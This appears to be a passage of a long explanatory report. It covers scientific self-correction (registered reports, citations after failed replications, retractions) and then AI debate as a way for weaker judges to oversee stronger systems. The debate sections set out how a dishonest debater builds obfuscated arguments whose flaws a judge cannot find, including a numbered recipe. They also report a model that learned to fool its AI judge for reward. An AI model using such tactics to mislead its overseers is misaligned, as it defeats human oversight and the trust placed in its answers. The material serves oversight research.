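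The second review would also usually miss invented data. The faked insurance study of honesty could have passed as a study that faithfully followed an approved plan. Someone who makes up data can follow the plan more exactly than an honest researcher, whose participants drop out and whose equipment breaks. However, guaranteed publication weakens one motive for fraud, because researchers can publish even a null result.

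Some of the best research can't be planned this way. Bednorz and Müller could have described how they would test new materials, but not what they would do on finding one that conducted electricity without resistance. Researchers may include unplanned analyses in a registered report if they label them, but a mostly exploratory study gains little from having its hypotheses approved. It makes more sense to publish such work as exploratory and then test its findings in a registered report, much as geneticists test variants found in one sample in a second.

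## Whether researchers stop crediting results that fail

Replication requirements, data policies and registered reports take effect before a paper is published. After publication, a failed replication matters only if other researchers respond to it. The easiest response to measure is whether they keep citing the original. Most universities consider citations in promotion decisions, so a paper that is still being cited continues to earn credit for its authors.

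### The failed papers had more citations

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared citations of 80 papers from three replication projects, 41 of them in psychology, 18 in economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had an average of 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. Papers that traders in prediction markets had expected to fail also had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting.

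The pattern may not be general. The psychology papers included only those with a prediction market, and in psychology alone the gap was small and not significant. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* concluded that citations in psychology do not predict replicability. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found the opposite pattern in systems biology, which builds mathematical models of living things. Reproducible models from 2013–2020 gained about 30% more citations than the others. One likely reason is that people who want to build on a model have to get it running first.

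The papers that failed were already cited more than the others before anyone tried to repeat them, so comparing the two groups can't show whether anyone reacted to the failures. A reaction would have narrowed the gap afterward, but it shrank by only about one citation a year, which chance could easily explain. However, the data covered at most four years after each project, and only one year for the *Nature* and *Science* papers.

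### The same papers before and after

Other studies have looked for a change in a paper's citations after the replication came out. In psychology, *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) used papers from the 2015 project, and *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) used failed replications from many sources. In economics, *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2022) used replications from a range of journals. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) examined "comments", short papers in the *American Economic Review* that challenge an earlier article in that journal.

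| Study | Original papers | Compared with | Change in citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Hippel | 98 in psychology | Papers that replicated | 5–9% fewer, not significant |
| Clark and colleagues | 228 in psychology, all failed | The same papers before the failure | 14% fewer on average |
| Coupé and Reed | 204 in economics | Similar papers that nobody had replicated | No clear penalty |
| Ankel-Peters and colleagues | 53 in economics | The same papers before the comment | No visible fall |

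The two psychology results are compatible. Clark and colleagues calculated that a study would need about 100 papers that failed to replicate to detect an immediate drop reliably, and von Hippel had 98 papers in all, including those that replicated. Clark's team also found that the decline grew over time. However, their estimate of the effect of failed replications would also include the effect of anything else that made psychologists warier in the same years, such as a general loss of faith in small samples. Von Hippel's comparison with papers that replicated avoids most of this problem, so the true figure may be below 14%.

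In economics, most of the challenged papers were cited more often per year after the comment than before it. Ankel-Peters and colleagues mainly judged the trends by eye, because they were looking for a sharp fall. When they ran a statistical test on 40 papers, the trend had changed significantly for 23, but citations were clearly declining for only five. Some comments disputed only part of a paper, or confirmed it. But later authors largely ignored even the comments that the team thought all of them should cite.

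A paper with 24 citations a year that loses 14% of them still has about 21. That may not be too many, since a single failed replication is often weak evidence against the original. A better test of the norm is what happens after a failed replication that a small sample cannot explain.

### Two famous effects after large failures

Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, chose studies whose replications had 23 to 211 times as many participants as the originals and found almost no effect. They read the papers that cited the original studies and judged whether each one used the original to support the effect.

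The 1988 study of people holding a pen between their teeth received 56 citations in 2015, the year before the 17-laboratory replication, and 41 in 2019. The favourable share fell from 88% to 78%, so the study received roughly a third fewer favourable citations in 2019 than in 2015. This was a real correction, but most of the papers citing the study still treated its result as sound.

The other well-known case was a 1998 paper on "ego depletion", the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. In 2016, 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants found an effect close to zero. The 1998 paper was cited 191 times in 2015 and 199 times in 2019, and 77% of citations after the replication were favourable, compared with 79% before it. Its defenders could point out that the laboratories had used a computer task from a later study instead of the original procedure. But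 few of the citing papers made that argument, because only about a fifth of them cited the replication.

### How often authors mention the failure

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that 12% of later citations of papers that failed to replicate acknowledged the failure. Von Hippel found that fewer than 3% of articles citing the original studies also cited the replication. The 2015 project reported 100 replications in a single paper, which made each one easy to miss. The pen replication was published in its own paper, and the share of articles citing the original study that mentioned the replication rose from 13% to 41% over three years.

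Many authors probably don't know about the replication, but that can't fully explain why they still cite the original. Ankel-Peters and colleagues checked 190 later papers in which economists cited their own work that a comment had challenged. Only 22 of these papers also cited the comment, although the original authors must have known about at least 37 of the 56 comments, because they had published replies to them. Hardwicke and colleagues found 60 articles that cited the replication and still cited the original favourably. About half gave a reason for siding with the original, most often a difference in method.

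### What a citation count misses

Some citations are criticisms, so a citation count can overstate how much credit a paper still has, though the effect seems small. When Ankel-Peters and colleagues used software to classify citations of the challenged economics papers, it labelled 0.7% as contrasting with the cited paper and 4.4% as supporting it. Nearly all the others merely mentioned the paper.

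Citation counts can also miss credit that researchers have withdrawn in other ways. Genetics journals stopped accepting new candidate-gene findings without a replication, and cold fusion researchers lost most of their access to journals and grants. Researchers could go on citing old papers in either field even though almost nobody funded or published new work of the same kind. The norm seems to work better when editors and funders apply it than when thousands of authors must each check their own reference lists.

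None of these citation studies covered textbooks or government policies. A tax office that redesigned its forms because of a study has no reference list to update, and may never learn that others could not reproduce the result.

### Retracted papers that stay in use

A retraction is a much clearer signal than a failed replication, because the journal withdraws the paper and marks it. Researchers who followed 218 retracted clinical trials found that citations fell 23% below the expected level in the month after retraction, and by a further 1.9% a month over the next two years. If those falls compound, the trials were being cited about half as often as expected by the end of that period. The immediate drop was 48% for authors with many retractions, whose cases had probably attracted more publicity. Coupé and Reed cite an estimate that when an author has a paper retracted, their earlier papers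 also lose 6.9% of their citations a year.

Hardwicke and colleagues cite earlier research showing that retracted papers still receive favourable citations. In medicine, such citations can affect treatment. One team identified 88 publications that had used retracted trials and judged that 45 would probably have reached different findings without those trials, with substantial differences in 39 of the 45. Only two had been corrected before the team contacted the authors.

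Retraction is also slow. The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers* describes 172 papers that researchers reported to journals in 2019 over irregular data and other problems. When editors acted, their notices appeared an average of five years after the paper. The trials in these papers have been cited more than 10,000 times.

### What replicators gain

The norm also depends on people doing replications, and the rewards for doing them look poor. Coupé, Logchies and Reed (2024), in *Do Replications Receive Fewer Citations?*, collected 428 replications in economics. These received an average of 3.2 citations a year, while the papers they replicated received 35.

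Coupé and colleagues argue that this is the wrong comparison for someone deciding what to work on. People tend to replicate famous papers, and an economist who skips the replication will probably not write a famous paper instead. Coupé and colleagues therefore compared each replication with three more realistic alternatives. The table shows the median replication's citations as a percentage of the alternative papers' citations.

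| Alternative papers | Against their average | Against their median |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the same year that cite the same original | 52% | 95% |
| The replicator's other papers from that year | 78% | 100% |
| Other papers in the same journal issue | 49% | 75% |

The second column is higher because a few highly cited papers raise the average, and replications are less likely than new work to be among them. A typical replication therefore receives only slightly fewer citations than new work, but it has less chance of being very successful. Replications that confirmed the original tended to do slightly worse than the others, though most of the differences were not significant. This is only weak evidence for the worry that replicators benefit from reporting failure.

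It may be harder to publish a replication and get recognition for it than to get it cited. Comments made up more than 10% of papers in the *American Economic Review* in the 1980s but 2–3% in recent years. Ankel-Peters and colleagues asked the journal's editors why. Orley Ashenfelter thought comments earn fewer "points" in tenure decisions. Robert Moffitt expected that many economists would rather write a new paper that criticises the old one than spend months arguing with its authors. People who write comments are also more junior than the authors they criticise, averaging nine years past their doctorate compared with 15. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* describes a similar reluctance among journals in psychology and management.

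### Putting the replication in front of readers

The Association for Psychological Science's *A Little Help to “Self-Correction”* points out that search engines such as Google Scholar favour highly cited papers, so a new replication appears well below the study it contradicts. Von Hippel recommends that search engines rank replications higher and that journals require anyone who cites a study to cite its replications too.

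Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, in *Did you know this study was replicated?*, describe a database that links original studies to their replications, with more than 2,100 pairs so far. It belongs to FORRT, a network that promotes training in reproducible research. Röseler recalls seeing a famous experiment on false memories on television, looking it up on a phone and finding two successful replications. Readers can also paste in a reference list, and FORRT's *Making Replications Count* offers a plug-in that tags replicated studies in a researcher's own library. The database mostly contains self-described replications, and its makers say it is neither comprehensive nor representative, so a study's absence from it is not evidence that nobody has tried to replicate that study.

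Some evidence suggests that alerts reach people who would otherwise not know about a retraction. When researchers emailed authors who had cited retracted papers, most of those who replied had been unaware of the retraction. A separate trial covered 86 medical publications that relied on retracted trials. Researchers got a reply, though not necessarily a correction, in 62% of cases when they emailed three authors and 40% when they emailed one.

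For failed replications, the most direct test is still under way. In *FLoRA-Notify*, Wallrich, Vaz and colleagues (2026) plan to randomly choose authors whose papers are online but not yet published in a journal, and tell them about replications of the studies they cite. No results seem to have appeared yet. The same researchers are also using a database of over 1,000 replications to compare citations of studies that failed to replicate with citations of matched controls. *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (2026) presents their preliminary results.

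Alerts can't do much about the economists who had already answered a comment and still didn't cite it in their later papers. A journal would have to enforce the citation, as data editors enforce the rules on code. It should also ask for more than a label. The FORRT plug-in can tag a study "Replication: Failure", but the tag doesn't show whether the second team tested 50 people or 5,000.

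## Arguments in AI debate that neither side can rerun

A scientist who doubts a published result can usually check it, given enough time, money and data. People who supervise AI systems may not be able to check a system's answers, because the system may know more than they do or work through far more steps than they could read. In AI debate, two such systems of about equal ability argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI, picks the winner. Developers would train the systems to win these debates, hoping that arguing for the correct answer is the easiest way to win.

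### How a judge might avoid repeating the work

Suppose an AI system claims that the design for a large bridge is safe. It splits this claim into ten smaller ones that together imply it, such as that each of ten sections can bear its load. A rival system picks the claim it thinks is false, and the first system splits that claim into ten more. After four rounds they reach something the judge can settle directly, such as whether one bolt is strong enough. The full argument has 10,000 claims at the bottom, but the judge rules on only one.

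If the bridge is unsafe, at least one of the ten claims in the first round must be false. A critic that can identify the false claim will choose it, do the same in each later round, and end at a faulty bolt. If the bridge is safe, every claim is true and the critic will find no faulty bolt. Either way, the judge gets the right answer without repeating the analysis.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and proved that an idealised version works even when the full argument is exponentially large. Their proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which nobody expected real systems to have. But researchers hoped that a system able to answer a hard question could also find the flaw in a false argument for the opposite answer.

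### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this hope was too optimistic. They had tested debate on physics problems, with people in all the roles. The judges were online workers who had answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so they were careful but would find the debated problems hard.

The early debates exposed several tricks that better rules could stop. For instance, a dishonest debater might make a vague statement and later choose whichever meaning was more convenient. Barnes and Christiano addressed this with cross-examination. With AI debaters, the opponent could question a saved copy of the system that made the statement, without access to what had been said since. In the human debates, a teammate who had read only the earlier part could take the copy's place.

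Researchers studying AI debate found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know the conclusion of such an argument is false, but neither knows which few steps are wrong. Cross-examination helps little because the debater who built the argument has no hidden knowledge to reveal.

The recipe for building one is fairly simple:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
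2. Pick a related smaller claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say.
3. Argue that the smaller claim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend each of those two statements in the same way, and keep going.

Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show why splitting an argument into many claims hides its flaw so well. Suppose a debater must defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that both sides consider 50% likely, and asserts "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, the second assertion is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first assertion is false and the second counts as true, because in logic an "if" statement can be false only when its condition holds. The debater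 can then split each assertion in a similar way. After 13 rounds there are 8,192 claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws without looking over every claim. However, they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find them, so they offer worked examples but no measured failure rate.

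### The factoring example

One simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a codebreaking challenge. Quick tests show that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody has published those numbers. The debate is about whether it has any smaller prime factors.

The honest debater argues that it does:

1. A certain mathematical lemma is true.
2. If the lemma is true, a certain test never wrongly labels a number as a product of smaller ones.
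3. The test labels RSA-2048 as such a product, so it has smaller prime factors.

The dishonest debater picks some number X, chosen so that both debaters find the first two lines below about equally believable, and argues the opposite:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. Apart from RSA-2048 itself, it has no prime factor larger than X.
3. It therefore has no smaller prime factors.

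The honest debater knows that the dishonest argument contains a false line but can't say which one. A debater who could always tell whether a factor lay above or below a given number could factor RSA-2048 by halving the range about a thousand times. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that the honest argument's proof of the lemma contains an error somewhere. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater divides the numbers into narrower ranges, and the honest debater divides the proof into smaller steps. For any single range or step, the objector can say only that there is a small chance it is wrong.

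Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding an error in a proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find an error means more than failing to factor the number. They knew of no such difference to point out to the judge in the physics debates.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can follow a strategy that takes little computation but forces an honest opponent to solve an intractable problem to win. Under the older rules, a debater who cannot point to a flaw loses, so a dishonest debater can use obfuscation to force a draw, according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025).

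### Why the judge can't tell the two cases apart

The judge could try distrusting any long argument that depends on every step, but honest arguments are often like that too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics. Each already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. On the simple claims at the ends of the branches, the debaters' widest disagreement was about 100% confidence against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which is probably too much to expect.

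Whether the argument is sound or obfuscated, the judge sees a complicated argument, a debater who says it very probably has no flaw, and an opponent who says it probably has one somewhere. Every step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is sound, and almost every step will be correct if it is obfuscated.

Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and the judge checks 100 of them at random. If the argument is false because of one bad step, the judge has a 1% chance of finding it. A sound argument would always pass this check and the flawed one would pass 99% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01. A judge who began at even odds should then be 50.3% sure that the argument is sound. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, the judge would need to check 9,500 steps, which is nearly the same as rerunning the whole argument.

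Random checks work much better if an argument can be false only when many of its steps are wrong. The table shows the result of the same 100 checks for a judge who starts at even odds.

| Bad steps needed to make the conclusion false | Chance that 100 checks find one | Chance that the argument is sound after a clean check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 53% |
| 100 | 64% | 73% |
| 300 | 95% | 96% |

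*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system claiming that most published papers support a certain statistical assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers and the system lists 66 as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of the 66 listings are wrong. A critic who checks one listing at random then has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error, and ten checks would almost certainly find one. But if the system lists only 50 papers, a single wrong listing is enough to overturn the majority, and the critic may have to check all 50 to find it.

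Li and colleagues think people should be suspicious of any argument that combines fuzzy human judgements and collapses if one of them is wrong. That seems right for a literature review but less helpful for mathematics, where a correct proof also depends on every step.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might still verify arguments too large for an unaided person to check, but that those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used to train the system. They also thought that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments small or robust enough to verify this way.

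### Three obstacles to rerunning a claim

A debater or judge may be unable to rerun a claim because the computation is too large, the claim rests on intuition, or only one side performed the experiment it reports. Obfuscation is a problem of large computations. Either debater could check any single step, but neither can check all the steps or work out which ones to check.

Intuition is a different obstacle because it may have no steps to inspect. A physicist who has solved thousands of problems may see at once that an answer is wrong, and an AI system can learn similar patterns from its training data. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they could prove to a layperson step by step. More debate may not help a judge evaluate such a claim. Knowing how often the same system's intuitions have been right on similar questions with known answers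 would help more. The two obstacles often occur together, though, because the honest debater may know by intuition that an obfuscated argument has a false conclusion.

If only one debater ran an experiment, the other lacks information. Extra computing power would not have helped anyone find out whether Surgisphere's patients existed. The opponent needs the original records, access to whoever supplied them, or the means to repeat the experiment. The debater who ran the experiment may also know exactly what is wrong with it, unlike a debater who makes an obfuscated argument. A rule designed for one of these obstacles could work badly for the others.

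### What recent experiments measured

Two recent experiments tested whether debate helps people judge factual claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Before and after three rounds of discussion with AI systems that could cite reference sources, the participants judged whether claims about the disease were true. In 448 sessions two systems debated, and in another 448 a single AI adviser argued for an answer that was right half the time.

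In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements across five conditions, using little-known scientific and technological developments as topics. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

| Experiment | Help for the judge | Correct before | Correct after |
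|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both experiments, debate helped and a single adviser did not. When a lone adviser in Rahman's experiment argued against a judge's correct first answer, the judge abandoned it about half the time. Even after a debate, judges were wrong in 30% of Rahman's sessions and 42% of Carro's. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding moved 369 judges of detective stories an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right.

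Results with AI judges are more mixed. In Carro's experiment, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, gave weak AI judges expert-level questions on which two stronger systems disagreed. After a standard debate, the judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers. Their accuracy was higher, at 62.1%, when the systems worked together to find the source of their disagreement and could change their answers. But Jiang and colleagues assumed that both systems were broadly honest, which a supervisor can't take for granted.

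In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI system solve coding and logic problems and another criticise the solution. The judge saw the problem and the whole solution, so the critic could not help just by revealing hidden evidence. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of stronger debaters with weaker judges. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what it said. An obfuscated argument would probably undermine this, because a critic that can't locate the flaw gives the judge nothing specific to check.

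Debate is meant mainly as a training method. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this use in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic trained alongside it, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's peak accuracy was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, because otherwise the critic wrote at great length and persuaded the judge to reject almost everything.

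### The missing test of obfuscation

None of these experiments seems to have tested whether a judge can resist an obfuscated argument. Elasky and colleagues say they did not test the assumptions about obfuscation that the wider case for debate depends on. Short debates about COVID-19 or little-known technologies leave little room for an argument with thousands of steps. A judge's 70% accuracy in such debates is therefore a poor guide to how often the judge would be right against a dishonest system that deliberately built an argument whose flaw nobody could find.

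Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, came closest by training AI systems on a protocol designed so that debaters gain nothing from obfuscation. They used small models and questions about long reading passages. The system meant to estimate whether each claim was true stayed at around 60% accuracy, and its opponent learned almost nothing. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow to save computation, built no set of arguments with hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation. Their result shows that the protocol is hard to train at that scale, but it gives little evidence about whether the protocol would stop obfuscation if training succeeded.

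A direct test would need long false arguments whose flaws the debaters demonstrably can't find, mixed with true arguments of similar length and style. Researchers could then measure how often judges accept the false arguments and how often they reject the true ones. Both rates matter, because a judge who rejected every long argument would never accept a false one but would also reject every correct answer that needed a long argument.

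## What a no-credit rule would do in AI debate

The simplest rule a judge could borrow from science is to give an argument no credit unless the judge or the opposing system can check every step the conclusion depends on. If an AI system says a bridge is safe because 10,000 smaller claims are all true, and nobody can check them all, the judge gives the argument no weight.

### What the simple rule gives up

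Researchers judge a debate method by its soundness, meaning that false answers do not win, and its completeness, meaning that true answers can win. The simple no-credit rule is very good for soundness because it never gives credit to an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can locate, but it is bad for completeness because it also denies credit to a long honest argument.

In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes pointed out that a judge can always preserve soundness by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, so she had never claimed that obfuscated arguments make soundness impossible. The hard part is ignoring obfuscated arguments without also ignoring honest ones that look the same.

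Suppose a judge hears 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. Sixty of the correct answers have arguments short enough to rerun. Forty of the wrong answers have obfuscated arguments, and the other 60 have flaws that the opponent can point out. A judge who credits every argument without a visible flaw will credit 140 answers, 71% of them correct. Under the no-credit rule, the judge will credit only 60 answers, all of them correct, and refuse the other 40 correct answers.

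The judge also needs to be able to leave a question open. If the judge must name a winner, denying credit to one side makes the other win, so a dishonest debater could beat any long honest argument by pointing out that nobody can check it. "No credit" should therefore mean "unresolved", much as a missing protocol was a reason to call cold fusion untested, not false.

A 2024 method called doubly-efficient debate relaxes the simple rule a little. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that one system writes out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge, the other disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. The opponent reruns the steps, so the judge has little work to do however long the argument is.

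But somebody still has to write the argument out. An AI system may have learned a shortcut from its training data, and a version of the argument that people could follow might be about as long as the training data. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a system that writes software. Under this method, it would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

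### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to credit some arguments that nobody writes out in full. One system, the prover, gives an answer and defends it. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. In the revised version of July 2026, a debate about the bridge would go like this:

1. The prover answers that the bridge is safe. The estimator gives a probability that this is true.
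2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into smaller ones, such as that each of ten sections can bear its load.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false among the smaller claims.
4. A trusted program draws one combination at random from those probabilities and works out whether the bridge would be safe. On average, this tests whether the new estimates agree with the old one. The prover gains if they differ in the direction it predicted and loses if they differ in the other direction.
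5. The prover picks one section, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that section and then for its parts.
6. When only a single bolt is left, the judge rules on it. The prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from the verdict, and in which direction.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so being right late in the debate outweighs earlier losses. The prover also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger the more the estimator agrees with the prover's answer.

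In older versions of debate, the opponent had to choose which claim to attack, and it had no basis for choosing when the argument was obfuscated. In this version, the prover chooses, and it can gain only by finding a claim that the estimator has misjudged.

### Why a liar gains almost nothing

Suppose the bridge is unsafe because one of the ten sections is weak, and neither system can identify it. The estimator gives a probability near zero that the bridge is safe. It then estimates that exactly one section is weak and that each is equally likely to be it. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in step 4.

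Each section now has a 90% chance of being strong enough, according to the estimator. If the judge could rule on a section directly, the prover might pick one and bet that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten it would gain 0.1, and one time in ten it would lose 0.9, so on average it would gain nothing. If it bet that 90% is too high, it would also gain nothing on average. The prover could expect to gain only if it had some idea which section was weak.

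A dishonest prover is then left with only the initial reward, which is close to zero because the estimator disagrees with its answer. An honest prover facing an honest estimator gets the full initial reward, so it does better.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover, some estimator can keep a liar's average gain close to zero with a limited amount of extra computation. That limit includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of claims per round, so ten claims contribute a factor of about a billion. They construct the estimator using a procedure that requires the right answers, so nobody could run it in practice. The proof guarantees that a good estimator exists, but researchers still have to find one through training, which was difficult in Guan and Hou's small experiment.

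### Why an honest argument can still lose

Now suppose the bridge is safe and the estimator is lying. It says that the bridge is almost certainly unsafe, that exactly one of the ten sections is weak, and that each is equally likely to be the weak one. It is wrong about the bridge by nearly 100 percentage points but wrong about each section by only ten. It does the same in later rounds, so its error shrinks to one point for a part of a section and a hundredth of a point for a single bolt. When the judge finds the bolt sound, the estimator loses almost nothing, because it had given the bolt a 99.99% chance of being sound.

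A lying estimator can thus give the same numbers about a safe bridge as an honest one gives about an unsafe bridge. Nothing in the debate distinguishes the two cases, so for safety the protocol rejects the prover's argument in both.

Honest provers can reliably win only with "stable" arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ. If the probability of each smaller claim is off by at most some amount, the probability of the main claim is off by at most ρ times that amount. If the main claim requires ten smaller claims to all be true, ρ is 10. If the main claim is that most papers in a field support some assumption, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is about 4. An estimator whose estimates are consistent with each other can then be 100 percentage points wrong about the main claim only if it is at least 25 points wrong about one of the papers. The prover can choose that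 paper, and the growing stakes make up for the smaller error.

Developers could set the protocol to tolerate a ρ of 10. But after four rounds, the systems would need roughly as many debates as there are bolts to get a useful training signal, so debate would save no work over checking every bolt. Conjunctive arguments, in which every step must be true, therefore fail in practice. The honest prover must also know the right answer to every smaller claim it makes, which rules out some stable arguments.

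Barnes admired the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is. She thought the protocol did not solve the physics examples she and Christiano had described. But she thought it possible that their honest debaters had used poor tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

### Catching lies by sampling

A newer protocol by Li and colleagues, from October 2026, handles the same class of arguments more simply. The first debater splits its claim into smaller ones and states which are true. If the second debater objects that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise the second debater picks one of the smaller claims at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues with that claim. A judge rules on the last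 claim.

If the first debater's answer is false, each round has at least a 1 in ρ chance of continuing with a false claim. After *d* rounds, the chance of catching the lie is at least 1 in ρᵈ, and repeating the debate raises that chance. The table shows the results for four-round arguments.

| What each claim depends on | ρ | Claims at the bottom | Debates needed for a 95% chance of catching a lie |
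|---|---|---|---|
| All of 10 smaller claims | 10 | 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| A majority of 99, with 66 said to be true | about 4 | 96 million | about 680 |
| A majority of 99, with 50 said to be true | 50 | 96 million | about 19 million |

If the judge allows a ρ of at most 4, only the second argument can earn credit. It has thousands of times as many claims as the first but is far easier to test, because its conclusion could be false only if many of its claims were false.

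The second debater needs to know only how the argument is structured, not which claims are false. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's. The guarantee covers each individual question, while the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about the judge's opinions comes from asking. To be right about the bridge 95% of the time, both when it is safe and when it is not, a judge would have to rule on at least 9,000 of the 10,000 bolts, even with an honest opponent's help. The no-credit rule may therefore be close to the best available policy for conjunctive arguments like this.

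*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the second debater, but its method has similar limits. According to Li and colleagues, either the argument must still hold when a small share of the answers it rests on are wrong, or the judgements must follow a simple algebraic pattern. Human judgements about bridges or medical studies seem unlikely to follow such a pattern.

These proofs assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who questions a single AI system and may make mistakes. The person accepts a claim once it passes enough checks, and rejects it as soon as it fails one or time runs out. Requiring more checks makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but also gives a true claim more chances to fail.

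Suppose each check has a 25% chance of exposing a false claim, and the person checking wrongly fails a true claim on 2% of checks. After ten checks, 6% of false claims and 82% of true ones survive. After 20 checks, 0.3% of false claims and 67% of true ones survive, so a person who adds checks to be safe could end up refusing a third of the true claims.

### Independent evidence and copies of one model

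Stable arguments have the same advantage as replication. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported in 2025 that an honest prover can always build one if enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. Their construction follows the mathematician John von Neumann's method of getting reliable results from unreliable parts by taking a majority vote.

Suppose five lines of evidence each point to the right answer 90% of the time. The table shows how often the majority is right, depending on how their errors are related.

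| Relation between the errors | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independent | 99.1% |
| All five share half of their errors | 94.9% |
| All five share every error | 90% |
| Errors always come in threes | 83.3% |

Five lines that share every error are no more reliable than one, as with the extra laboratories that confirmed Benveniste's result using the same flawed method. If they share half their errors, adding lines can't raise the figure above 95%. In the last row, the majority does worse than a single line because whenever one line is wrong, just enough others are also wrong to outvote the rest.

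The first version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper defined stability by limiting the error in each claim given the answers to earlier ones, which in effect excluded errors that come in groups. Chen, Li and Xun found that this definition had led to an error in the main theorem, and they joined the paper to fix it. The corrected definition limits each claim's error separately, so it has to allow for cases like the one in the last row.

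In AI debate, the five lines of evidence might come from five copies of one model. Each copy could search different sources, but all five have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. Agreement among five copies should therefore count for less than agreement among five strangers. How much less depends on how often the copies make the same errors, which researchers would have to measure for each kind of question.

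There is also a reason to use copies in debate. In replies to comments in 2025, Irving explained that the method assumes two debaters with similar knowledge, such as two copies of one model. If the prover were much stronger than its opponent or very different from it, it could hide flaws that the opponent could not find. Developers could therefore use copies as the debaters but require evidence that does not depend on how the copies think, such as a load test on the finished bridge.

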